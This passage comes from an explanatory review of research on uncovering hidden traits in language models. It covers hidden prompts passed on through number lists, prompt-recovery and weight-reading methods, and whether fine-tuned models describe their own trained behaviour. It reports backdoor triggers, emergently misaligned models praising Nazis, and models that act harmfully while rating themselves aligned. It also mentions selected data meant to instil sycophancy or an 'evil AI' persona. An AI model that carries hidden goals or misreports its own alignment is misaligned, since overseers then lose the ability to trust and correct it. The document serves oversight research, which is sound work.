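Adding up thirty independent lists makes the gap between the averages thirty times as large, but the random spread only √30 times as large. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √30, or about 5.5:

d₃₀ = √30 × 0.43 ≈ 2.37.

Converting back gives an AUC of Φ(2.37/√2) ≈ 0.95, where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point. The same calculation predicts 0.83 for ten lists, and Amram measured 0.84. For owl numbers compared with no-prompt numbers, it predicts 0.71 from thirty lists, and the measured value was 0.70.

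Olmo's 0.61 on owl and train numbers corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.52 per list, so each answer the model gave when asked contributed little.

PHLE misses much of the trace. The ceiling for one owl or train list is 0.88, and PHLE would need about fifteen lists to match it. The gap is far larger when owl numbers are compared with no-prompt numbers. For one list, the ceiling is 0.97 and PHLE scores 0.54, so PHLE would need several hundred lists to reach the ceiling. The simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained on panda lists did about as poorly as PHLE. In Amram's experiment, a single list was nearly enough to identify the prompt for someone who had the generating model and the exact prompts, though such traces look faint to most readers.

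### Answers that are wrong in a consistent way

Two entries in the table are far below 0.5. When asked whether owl numbers came from the owl writer or from the writer with no prompt, Olmo scored 0.02 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.21. The 0.02 means Olmo almost always rated the ordinary lists as more owl-like than the real owl lists. Reversing its verdicts would give a score of 0.98, much better than PHLE's 0.70.

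Olmo's answers did carry the information in this case, but the scores were reversed. A model with a mistaken idea of how an owl lover continues a list would produce scores like these. Amram reports them without reversing them, because nobody could tell that they need reversing without some lists whose writer is already known. An overseer who trusted the answers would have done worse than chance, but with a few such lists could have reversed the scores and had an excellent detector.

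The 0.36 for secret harm is much weaker evidence of a reversal than the 0.02. When Amram shuffled the writers' labels at random, PHLE's AUCs for thirty answers typically fell within a band about 0.3 wide around 0.5. Guessing could therefore produce the 0.36, which is near the edge of such a band, or the 0.61 on owl and train numbers, but not the 0.02.

### Six candidate prompts and a second family of models

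An investigator choosing between only two candidates already knows most of the answer, so Amram also tried six prompts at once: owl love, train love, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, and no prompt. The guess is the candidate with the highest total log-probability. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. PHLE was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, while the generating model with the real prompts identified every hidden intention from ten answers.

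The models that were asked stayed at chance. They strongly favored one option, with GPT-4.1 choosing "no prompt" for 91% of the answers and Olmo for 62%, so their totals led to the same guess for every writer. A constant preference like this affects a choice among six options but not an AUC, which depends only on how the texts rank against one another. Amram estimated each model's preferences on other questions and subtracted them, which raised the two classifiers only to 17% and 23%. The same correction raised PHLE to 62%. The base model also has a default, because it gives almost any chatbot's text the highest probability under a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, so Amram had to leave that description off the list.

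PHLE also worked when the base model came from a different developer. On Olmo's answers, the base model of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B separated secret harm from no prompt with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base model. Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own base model. The post-trained models transferred worse, even with the exact system prompts. Qwen Instruct had an AUC of 0.61 on Olmo's answers, and Olmo Instruct had 0.73 on Qwen's. Telling secret harm from secret friendship was harder across families. Olmo's base model had an AUC of only 0.68 on Qwen's answers, with an uncertainty of 0.10.

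Amram suspects that base models resemble one another because they learned the same task from similar text, while developers' post-training methods differ. A model that has to express a love of owls through numbers might favour numbers that are common in field guides to owls, an association any base model could have learned. Whatever the cause, a model with different weights can recover part of the trace, so PHLE doesn't depend on privileged access and can't be used to show that a model has it.

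### What the headers detect

A high AUC shows that a pair of headers separates two writers, but not that the trait named in the headers is the reason. Amram replaced the specific description of a secretly harmful assistant with a vague one, which said only that the assistant had a hidden intention and no opportunity to act on it. The vague header separated secret harm from no prompt as well as the specific one did, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also separated the owl writer from no prompt, with an AUC of 1.00, although the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. In most direct comparisons between the two writers, the owl writer's answers looked more like those of an assistant with a hidden intention. The vague header therefore mostly detects whether the writer had any system prompt.

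Part of the 0.94 for secret harm against no prompt may therefore come from the mere presence of a prompt. The comparison with the secretly friendly writer is better evidence, because both writers have a prompt and the prompts differ only in the intention. PHLE reached 0.88 there, while neither model that was asked got above 0.64. None of the headers written for the other comparisons separated these two writers in the right direction. On number lists, however, PHLE could not distinguish the two secret intentions (0.52).

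For animals, the wording of the headers mattered less than their content. Three rewordings of the owl and train headers left the AUC for thirty answers between 0.87 and 1.00. On number lists, the score fell gradually as the header's description got further from the true trait, from 0.91 with a header about owls to 0.85 with one about birds and 0.72–0.73 with headers about animals in general or about dogs. We would expect roughly this pattern if the base model associates numbers with the meaning of the description, but the pattern did not appear on text or on Qwen's number lists.

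Some of what PHLE detects in text may be vocabulary that slipped past the filters. When Amram told the owl and eagle writers not to mention their animals and adjusted the headers to match, the base model could no longer tell their texts apart (0.56), although the generating model still could. Some signal remained in number lists (0.70), which cannot contain animal words.

The size of a PHLE score is also misleading. If it were a true log-likelihood ratio, a score of 0.7 nats, like that of the answer about the group assignment, would mean odds of 2 to 1 in favour of secret harm. Amram compared scores with outcomes and found that the scores typically overstate the evidence by a factor of about three, so the real odds are nearer 1.2 to 1. Sums over thirty answers can also be biased towards one hypothesis. An investigator can correct for this by prompting the audited model with each hypothesis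 and scoring the results, if the prompted model writes as the suspected one does. A correction taken from another model or another pair of hypotheses can be worse than having no evidence.

### What the wrong answers imply

A fresh copy of the writer answered the question, so its failure shows only that it could not decode the text. Amram's conclusion that the model cannot report these signals is broader than the experiments support, because the original copy, with the prompt still in its context, might have been able to report its instruction.

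The classifier had to reply with one letter, which left it no room to reason. It also judged each answer alone, so it could not count digits across thirty lists. PHLE runs the model twice, once for each hypothesis, and a program subtracts the results. The asked model would have to estimate both results and compare them before producing its first token. However, the question named the two candidates, so the model did not have to think of owls itself. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed when asked an open question. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, GPT-5.4-mini searched for the prompt behind similar data without a list of candidates and never named the trait in twenty attempts.

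Amram also takes the results as a sign that the model contains information its assistant persona is unaware of. The experiments do not establish this, because only post-trained models were asked the question. A base model might do just as badly if asked which prompt was used to generate a text, and the difficulty would then come from answering the question, not from the persona.

All these traits came from prompts, but developers often worry about traits that training put into the weights. In an experiment closer to that case, Amram fine-tuned student copies of Olmo on each writer's filtered answers and collected new answers from them without a system prompt. PHLE separated the students of the secretly harmful writer from those of the secretly friendly one with an AUC of 0.92, while asking models reached at most 0.54. But the students of the secretly harmful writer were no more harmful than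 other students when given the chance. They may have learned only to imitate a style of writing, so there may have been no intention for any model to report.

### Whether larger models would answer better

Linguists saw the same gap earlier, when they tested whether language models know grammar. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that asking a model to judge sentences gave worse results than directly comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. They warned that a model may have knowledge it fails to show when asked. Amram's secret-harm result fits this warning well.

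For grammar, however, the better method depends on the model's size. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found an even clearer reversal with sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Small models did better on such pairs when judged by their probabilities. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4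 was right up to 95.3% of the time, much more often than when judged by its probabilities.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely use capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted, so this formatting distorts the probabilities of both sentences but matters less when the sentences are part of a question. Replacing the capitals with random symbols, which are even more unusual, supported this explanation. Reading probabilities lost more accuracy than asking the model did, and the number of cases in which asking was more accurate rose from five to twelve.

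The main model Amram tested had 7 billion parameters, well within the range where asking a model does worse than reading its probabilities. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and had not written the texts it judged. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would answer. But grammar may be an easier subject for a large model than hidden traits, because people write a great deal about which sentences are correct and almost nothing about how someone who loves owls would continue a list of numbers.

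Better answers could also come from something other than self-knowledge. Song and colleagues found that each model's answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than they matched those of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, even though both were usually correct. The large models seem to have learned facts about grammar that they can state, separately from the patterns they follow when generating text. Pasternak points out that this conclusion rests on failing to find an effect, and a more sensitive test might find one.

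## Recovering a hidden trait in words from the text it produced

Amram's method can only choose among descriptions that an investigator has written, so an overseer who doesn't think of owls won't test for them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, published in September 2026, Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts produce the description from the data. GPT-5.4-mini failed at this task, but the much smaller model that wrote the lists could usually name the trait once an optimiser had turned the lists into something the model could read as an instruction.

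### Why the data point to one prompt

Suppose a model with the hidden system prompt *s\** answers queries *x* with responses *y*. To test another candidate prompt *s*, a researcher puts it in the same model and measures how improbable the responses are on average:

L(*s*) = E[−log p(*y* | *x*, *s*)].

The model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt varies. The loss then splits into two parts:

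L(*s*) = E[H(p(· | *x*, *s\**))] + E[KL(p(· | *x*, *s\**) ‖ p(· | *x*, *s*))].

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the writer's responses are even to someone who knows the true prompt. It does not depend on *s*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no prompt can fit the data better than the one that generated it. (The 0.0021 nats per digit that separated the biased digit writer from the ordinary one was a KL divergence.)

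Another prompt might still fit equally well. The argument rules this out with a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The theorem concerns the distance between the activations that two different prompts produce at the last token. This distance varies so smoothly with the model's weights that it must be zero either for all weights or only for a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues exclude the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. A model that starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps therefore gives the two prompts different activations with probability one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts extend the result from activations to output probabilities.

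The theorem only guarantees that the probabilities differ, and the difference may be tiny. Telling apart two prompts that differ by a comma may take far more text than anyone will ever collect, so we can expect real data to reveal at most the gist of the prompt. Real data also break the theorem's assumptions. A dataset contains ten thousand lists rather than the full distribution, Qwen's sampling settings drop unlikely tokens and penalise repetition, a filter removes badly formatted lists, and computers round their numbers. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the best prompt among the enormous number of possible ones.

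### How SALVE works

The search method is SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). It starts with a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replace the system prompt and can take any values, unlike the vectors for an ordinary prompt, which come from a fixed vocabulary. The vectors are initially random, and an optimiser adjusts them over 2,500 steps to make the teacher's lists as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights.

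The soft prompt now fits the data well, but it is a block of numbers, not readable text. SALVE leaves it in the system-prompt position and prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt. A short prefill, such as an opening quotation mark, makes the model more likely to comply. Sometimes the model describes the trait, but often it outputs the generic "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the user's request.

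SALVE therefore uses a beam search to build the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts. It then places each extended prompt, now in ordinary words, in the system-prompt position and measures the loss on 256 of the teacher's lists. The four best prompts go on to the next round, for up to twelve rounds, and the result is the prompt with the lowest loss from any round. A full run takes about an hour and a half on one data-centre GPU.

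For the cat-loving teacher, the best recovered prompt describes an enthusiastic, knowledgeable assistant that loves cats deeply, fills every response with joy and admiration for them, and considers them its favourite topic. The real prompt was the familiar one about loving owls, with cats in place of owls. The recovered version has the right meaning but adds some invented detail about expertise.

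### How often the recovered prompt named the animal

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls), with five runs per animal. The last column of the table gives the share of answers in which Qwen named the animal as its favourite when given that row's prompt.

| Prompt | Loss on the data | Runs naming the animal | Qwen names the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
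| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| From SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| From SALVE without beam search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| From LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| From GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| From GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap between the default prompt and the real one. The version without beam search, which samples hundreds of complete prompts and keeps the best, named these animals equally well. LARGO, an earlier method for attacking chatbots, also asks the model to read out a soft prompt, but it takes only one reading per round and uses that to start the next. On the owl data, LARGO's best-fitting prompt described an enthusiast for "Bumblebee like birds".

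GBDA, which searches directly for a string of tokens, found gibberish that fitted the data almost as well as LARGO's text but barely changed Qwen's favourite animal. Five other direct search methods also never named the animal. A prompt can therefore capture much of what is unusual about a set of lists without expressing the trait in readable form.

GPT-5.4-mini worked without gradients. In each of fifty rounds, it saw five example lists and the twenty best prompts so far with their scores, then proposed eight more prompts. For the cat data, it suggested a "strict numeric puzzle solver". The procedure can work, since it found the rule in all five runs when the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7. But the cat trait barely shows in a single list, so seeing five lists at a time gave the model very little evidence of it.

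### Data that had taught the student almost nothing

Hu, Koyejo and Potts repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 7B and two Llama models. The Llama students hardly changed their favourite animal after training on the teachers' lists, yet SALVE still recovered prompts that named the animal. The lists must therefore have encoded the trait, even though the students hardly picked it up. A developer who trains a student on some text and sees no change in its behaviour cannot conclude that the text is free of hidden traits.

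The results of two changes to the training support this explanation. The first change added sixteen meaningless tokens, either random tokens or emojis, to the student's system prompt, which gave training more places to store something like an instruction. The second trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. Both changes strengthened the effect and made the Llama students acquire the teachers' preferences. Training the same number of parameters at the output end did not have a comparable effect.

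However, when the researchers diluted the Qwen data with unrelated numbers, the student's preference and SALVE's success faded at about the same levels of dilution. Dilution weakens the trace, which affects any method of reading it.

### Steered teachers and selected data

SALVE did much worse when the teacher got its preference from a steering vector, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search considered a prompt that named the animal but chose a different prompt that fitted the data better. There may have been no good prompt to find, since no prompt had generated these lists and perhaps no sentence affects the numbers as the vector does.

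Even the 22 successes are less useful than they sound, because a run counted as a success if its prompt contained the animal's name anywhere. One prompt for an eagle teacher was a repetitive list of eagles, falcons, hawks and owls, and one for a dog teacher was a survey question about neutering dogs. Someone who did not already know the trait might not have recognised it from either prompt.

The results were better when the trait came from how the data was selected. The researchers started with 740,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They kept the 25,000 pairs in which a hidden prompt most increased a small Olmo model's preference for the preferred answer. One hidden prompt called for extreme sycophancy, and the other described an evil AI that wants people to suffer. SALVE then used that Olmo model and four unrelated models to search for a prompt that explained the selected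 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about the behaviour the data would teach. At least one guess was right 65% of the time for sycophancy and 75% of the time for the evil AI.

On randomly chosen pairs, the scores were zero except in one run, where SALVE returned an empty prompt and Claude still guessed sycophancy from it 40% of the time. Sycophancy is an easy guess about any chatbot, so the 75% is the more convincing figure.

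### How much of the work the optimiser does

The optimiser arguably does the detecting, so the result may not show that the model already had access to information about the cats and only needed help reporting it. The optimiser goes through the ten thousand lists four times and adjusts the soft prompt wherever that makes the numbers more probable. By the time anyone asks the model a question, the optimiser has condensed the evidence into an instruction, and the model only has to repeat what is in its context.

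This objection is right about where the evidence comes from, but the optimiser can't put the trait into words. GBDA also uses gradients on the same data, and it produces gibberish. The model turns the vectors into a sentence about cats, and nobody trained it to do that. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, had found this ability on a smaller scale. They taught Google's Gemma a new word by adjusting only the word's vector until the word made Gemma give a certain kind of answer, such as a wrong one. Gemma could then often explain in English what the word meant, although it had never seen a definition.

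The model's probabilities therefore reflect the trait, and the model can name the trait once it has a suitable input. But it fails to infer the trait from the numbers when someone simply shows it the text. It may fail partly because it has too little evidence. The soft prompt draws on ten thousand lists, while Amram's classifiers judged one answer at a time. A model that could weigh thousands of lists together might do better, even without an optimiser.

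Like PHLE, SALVE needs no privileged access. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the same optimisation, and unrelated models also recovered the traits on the selected pairs.

The model's translation can also lose or distort information. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to describe soft prompts in words, and its descriptions kept on average only 32% of the soft prompts' performance. A description can work without making sense to people. When Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for one-sentence answers and asked for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also worked on Google's larger Gemini model.

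Amram also worries that a model with a malicious goal might leave it out of the description. An investigator could use SALVE to suggest hypotheses and then test them with a base model's probabilities, but might never test the real goal if the model leaves it out.

### Reading a trait from a student's weights

If a student has already trained on the text, an investigator can look for the trait in the student's weights, without the original data. Amjith and colleagues do this with a method they call the weight lens. They first compute a direction for each candidate word from the original model's activations on phrases such as "This is a cat", minus the average for the other candidates. They then measure how strongly the student's LoRA corrections write along that direction:

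score(*w*) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²,

where τ_w is the direction for the word *w* and ΔW_m is the correction to the *m*-th weight matrix. The student never has to answer a question.

The lens ranked the right trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students, and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, it ranked a closely related word first: "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. When the researchers ranked only thirty animals or thirty colours, the lens put the trait first for 25 students, compared with at most 17 when they used the probabilities of the student's own answers.

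When teachers hated something, the lens at first picked up the attitude but not its target. The top words for their students included "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing was never in the top ten. The researchers then adjusted the lens to score phrases, and "hate" plus the hated thing scored higher than "love" plus the same thing for 18 of 19 such students. Two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named cats when asked which animal they hated, so their weights could contain an attitude that their answers did not express.

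The weight lens needs a list of words. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid even that by comparing several students of one teacher. Each student trains on a different task, such as continuing lists of numbers, continuing lists of minerals or summarising news. The researchers assume that the teacher's trait changes every student's weights in much the same way, while the skills for each task change them by varying amounts. They take the average change and scale down the directions in which the students disagree:

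û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between students. The estimate is accurate if the trait is much more consistent than any skill. If its variance relative to its squared average is a tenth of any skill's, then about 1% at most of the estimate's squared length points away from the trait, apart from a small error term.

Removing this direction from a student suppressed its animal preference with little effect on the task. To find out what the direction meant, Egan and colleagues subtracted it several times, and the model began to mention the animal even in answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?" This is strange because subtracting it more than once pushes the model the opposite way from its training. They tested the method only on animal preferences in one Qwen model. They also warn that the method always returns some direction,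 whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so an investigator still has to work out from the model's altered answers whether it has one.

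## Whether models can describe traits they were trained to have

An overseer can ask a model about a trait it was trained to have without showing it any of its own outputs. The model must then answer with no text to examine and, unlike a model given the trait in a system prompt, no instruction to consult. In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* that fine-tuned models can often answer such questions correctly. They called this behavioural self-awareness, the ability to describe a learned behaviour when the training data contained examples of it but never named it. In later studies, one model followed a trained rule but rarely stated it, and some models described themselves in ways that fitted other models almost as well. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different kinds of self-knowledge.

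### Models that called themselves risk-seeking

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned large models such as GPT-4o on examples of risky decisions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In one example, people chose a 50% chance of winning $100 over a guaranteed $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so someone who always takes the gamble prefers risk. The examples never used words like "risk", but when the researchers asked the model how it made decisions, it answered "bold" and "risk-seeking".

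The group then trained a model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, again without labelling the flaws. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The low alignment score led the researchers to test the model on questions unrelated to programming, and it praised the Nazis and suggested poisoning a husband. They had discovered emergent misalignment, a problem they hadn't been looking for, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in general.

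Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). For example, they asked the risk-trained model whether it preferred risk or safety, and how fine-tuning had changed its choices between lotteries. They also used a game from the original study, in which the model learns to get another person to say a secret word without saying it first, and then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say. The table gives the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

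| Trained behaviour | LoRA of rank 32, all layers | LoRA of rank 1, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

A change along a single direction was therefore enough to produce both the behaviour and a description of it.

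### Why one vector can be enough

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already examined what the risk training adds to Gemma 3 12B. They trained a LoRA correction on a single layer and measured its effect at twenty tokens from a training example and twenty from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The correction shifted the activations along almost the same line at every token. They also trained a model to avoid risk and converted the vector it learned directly into scores for words. The ten highest-scoring words included "cautious", "cautions" and "lowering".

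The same push could therefore make the model take the guaranteed $50 and answer "cautious" when asked about itself. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Betley's result requires a model to use privileged access to its own internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow a more modest explanation, that training for risky choices also trained the model to describe itself as risk-seeking. Wang's vector shows that this could be enough, because a model with a stronger tendency towards everything connected with risk would give the right answer without examining its own behaviour.

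The training also did not activate a general capacity for self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the vectors for gambling and insecure code. When they used one domain's vector and asked about the other domain, only 10–22% of answers counted as self-aware.

Conditional behaviour is harder for models to report. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to gamble only when a trigger appeared in its prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the untrained model when asked about the backdoor. Betley's group had obtained better results on this task. Here too a single vector could produce the behaviour, and preliminary evidence suggests it worked by changing how the model attended to the trigger. Such a change need not make the model more likely to produce words about triggers.

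### Misaligned models that rate themselves

If self-descriptions follow training, they should change again when further training reverses the behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them broadly harmful, and then trained the same models on the correct answers. At each stage, they scored the most harmful of ten answers to each test question and asked the models to rate themselves in four ways. In one of these, the model answered an unrelated question in either of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

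On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models scored near zero for both harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness. After training on the wrong answers, the averages were 0.71 and 0.62. After training on the correct answers, they fell to 0.43 and 0.14. Across fifteen models, including some trained on insecure and then secure code, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. But self-ratings recovered much more than behaviour, mainly because of the two smaller models. These remained harmful while describing themselves as mostly harmless, so an overseer who used self-ratings to check the repair would have approved them too early.

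Whether a model describes itself as misaligned also depends on the kind of harmful data it was trained on. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but less extreme split.

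The models that called themselves aligned still rated themselves as more misaligned than before training, at between 0.28 and 0.41 compared with 0.04. The ratings had moved in the right direction, but not far enough to change which of two descriptions the models chose. A developer could have detected the change by comparing ratings from before and after training, but not by only asking the finished model to choose a description.

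Weckauff and colleagues explain the accurate reports with the Persona Selection Model, the hypothesis that Amram set out to test. If training on bad financial advice makes the model play a malicious character, the character will also describe itself as malicious, which requires no access to internal states. This doesn't explain why training on insecure code would produce a character that does harm but claims to be aligned. In a preliminary analysis, the directions in activation space that represented harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, so training may be able to change one much more than the other.

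### A rule that the model follows but does not state

Unlike a preference for gambling, an arbitrary rule may have no obvious name. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version was trained on recipes for 900 dishes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. Another wrote its own recipes and received higher rewards for those with fewer banned ingredients. Agarwal never stated the rule to either version. He then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes.

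| Result | Untrained | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses none of the five for its own dish | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Says a chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it would avoid (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when told that it was trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The untrained model had no ban to report, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.16 does not show a loss of self-knowledge. The untrained model scored 0.48 only because it happened to name some of the five banned ingredients as ones it would avoid. The best score, 0.76, came from another version, which Agarwal rewarded for avoiding the ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef. That training failed, and the model used banned ingredients in about 97% of its own lists. The measure therefore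 depends heavily on how readily a model writes words like "butter". A perfect score would also often have required a wrong answer, because the question asked only for ingredients that a chef would use in that particular dish.

The answers about chefs suggest that training had made the model avoid naming the banned ingredients in general, even when it was describing someone else's cooking, so it could hardly report that it avoids butter. Agarwal added twenty examples in which the model correctly listed all five banned ingredients, but the score stayed at 0.16. The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the loss, but the trained models still followed a rule about 90% of the time while almost never stating it.

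Agarwal argues that the model can still access the information and fails only when it has to list its constraints. The evidence is that the model's answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted the contents of its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient. But leaving butter out of a list of ingredients is an instance of the trained behaviour, so the correct answer may come from the habit rather than from knowledge of it.

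### The question about AI agents in general

In these experiments, researchers gave the model a new trait and asked about it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead asked twelve models, including three frontier models with and without reasoning, to predict their ordinary behaviour in nine sets of tests. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The model predicted its rate for each subject, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

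Even a good prediction would not show self-knowledge, because a model may rely on general knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Both versions contain the same information and differ only in subject, so a model that uses knowledge of itself should do better when asked about itself.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
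|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the tests | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

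The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about the model itself had no detectable benefit. A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 and +0.27). Models did describe themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than about AI agents in general.

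There may have been little to know about any one model. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model as

1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result was about 0.04 for tests of academic knowledge, where all models find the same subjects hard, but as high as 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow policies. On the two sets of agent tests, models did predict better when asked about themselves (+0.11 and +0.22) than about agents in general (−0.09 and +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21), so even here the useful information was probably not about the model being asked. In these tests the model saw only the opening of a long interaction,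 which makes the task hard for any predictor.

### Which controls separate the explanations

These findings differ partly because the traits differ in kind. "Risk-seeking" is a concept the model already has that covers thousands of choices, and training can strengthen the concept as a whole. Agarwal's five ingredients have no such concept in common, so the model could learn to avoid each one separately. Models trained on insecure code or bad legal advice became broadly harmful but still chose the aligned description, so how broad a trait is doesn't fully explain the difference.

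The experiments also set different tasks. Betley's and Vaugrante's models had to report a large change in a known direction, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models to say in which situations an existing tendency is stronger. A model could correctly report that training had made it more likely to give in to users, yet be unable to report whether it gives in more often about law or chemistry.

The question about AI agents in general tests a third possibility, that a model describes itself accurately only because it knows what assistants are like. That knowledge can't explain why a model trained to write insecure code on purpose says that it does, because ordinary assistants don't. But the question would still be useful for fine-tuned models. If a vector strengthens everything connected with risk, a risk-trained model might also call other agents risk-seeking. Agarwal's question about chefs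 is a similar test, and in that case training changed what the model wrote about other people as well as about itself.

Random traits rule out general knowledge more thoroughly. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each agent scored an option as

ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅,

where the *x* values are features such as ceiling height and the weights ω are random numbers from −100 to 100, and chose the option with the higher score. The models saw fifty choices per agent but never the weights. Asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing as Macbeth, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights its own choices revealed, and GPT-4o-mini's 0.50. The untrained models managed only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats explains almost none of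 the success.

But the weights can be worked out from the training choices, so a different model trained on the same choices might report them equally well. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by training two models on the same facts about how one of them behaves, such as whether it would answer a question with an even or an odd number, and then asking both to predict its behaviour on new questions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. The method failed on longer outputs such as stories. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to two models with 8 billion parameters, using yes-or-no claims about their behaviour, and found that the outside model did just as well.

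Comparing a model's self-reports before and after training can show that they change with the trained trait, and training it to have random traits can show that it isn't just guessing what a typical assistant is like. Only a comparison with another model that has the same information can show that a model has privileged access to its own traits, and the evidence from that test is mixed.

### Training models to report

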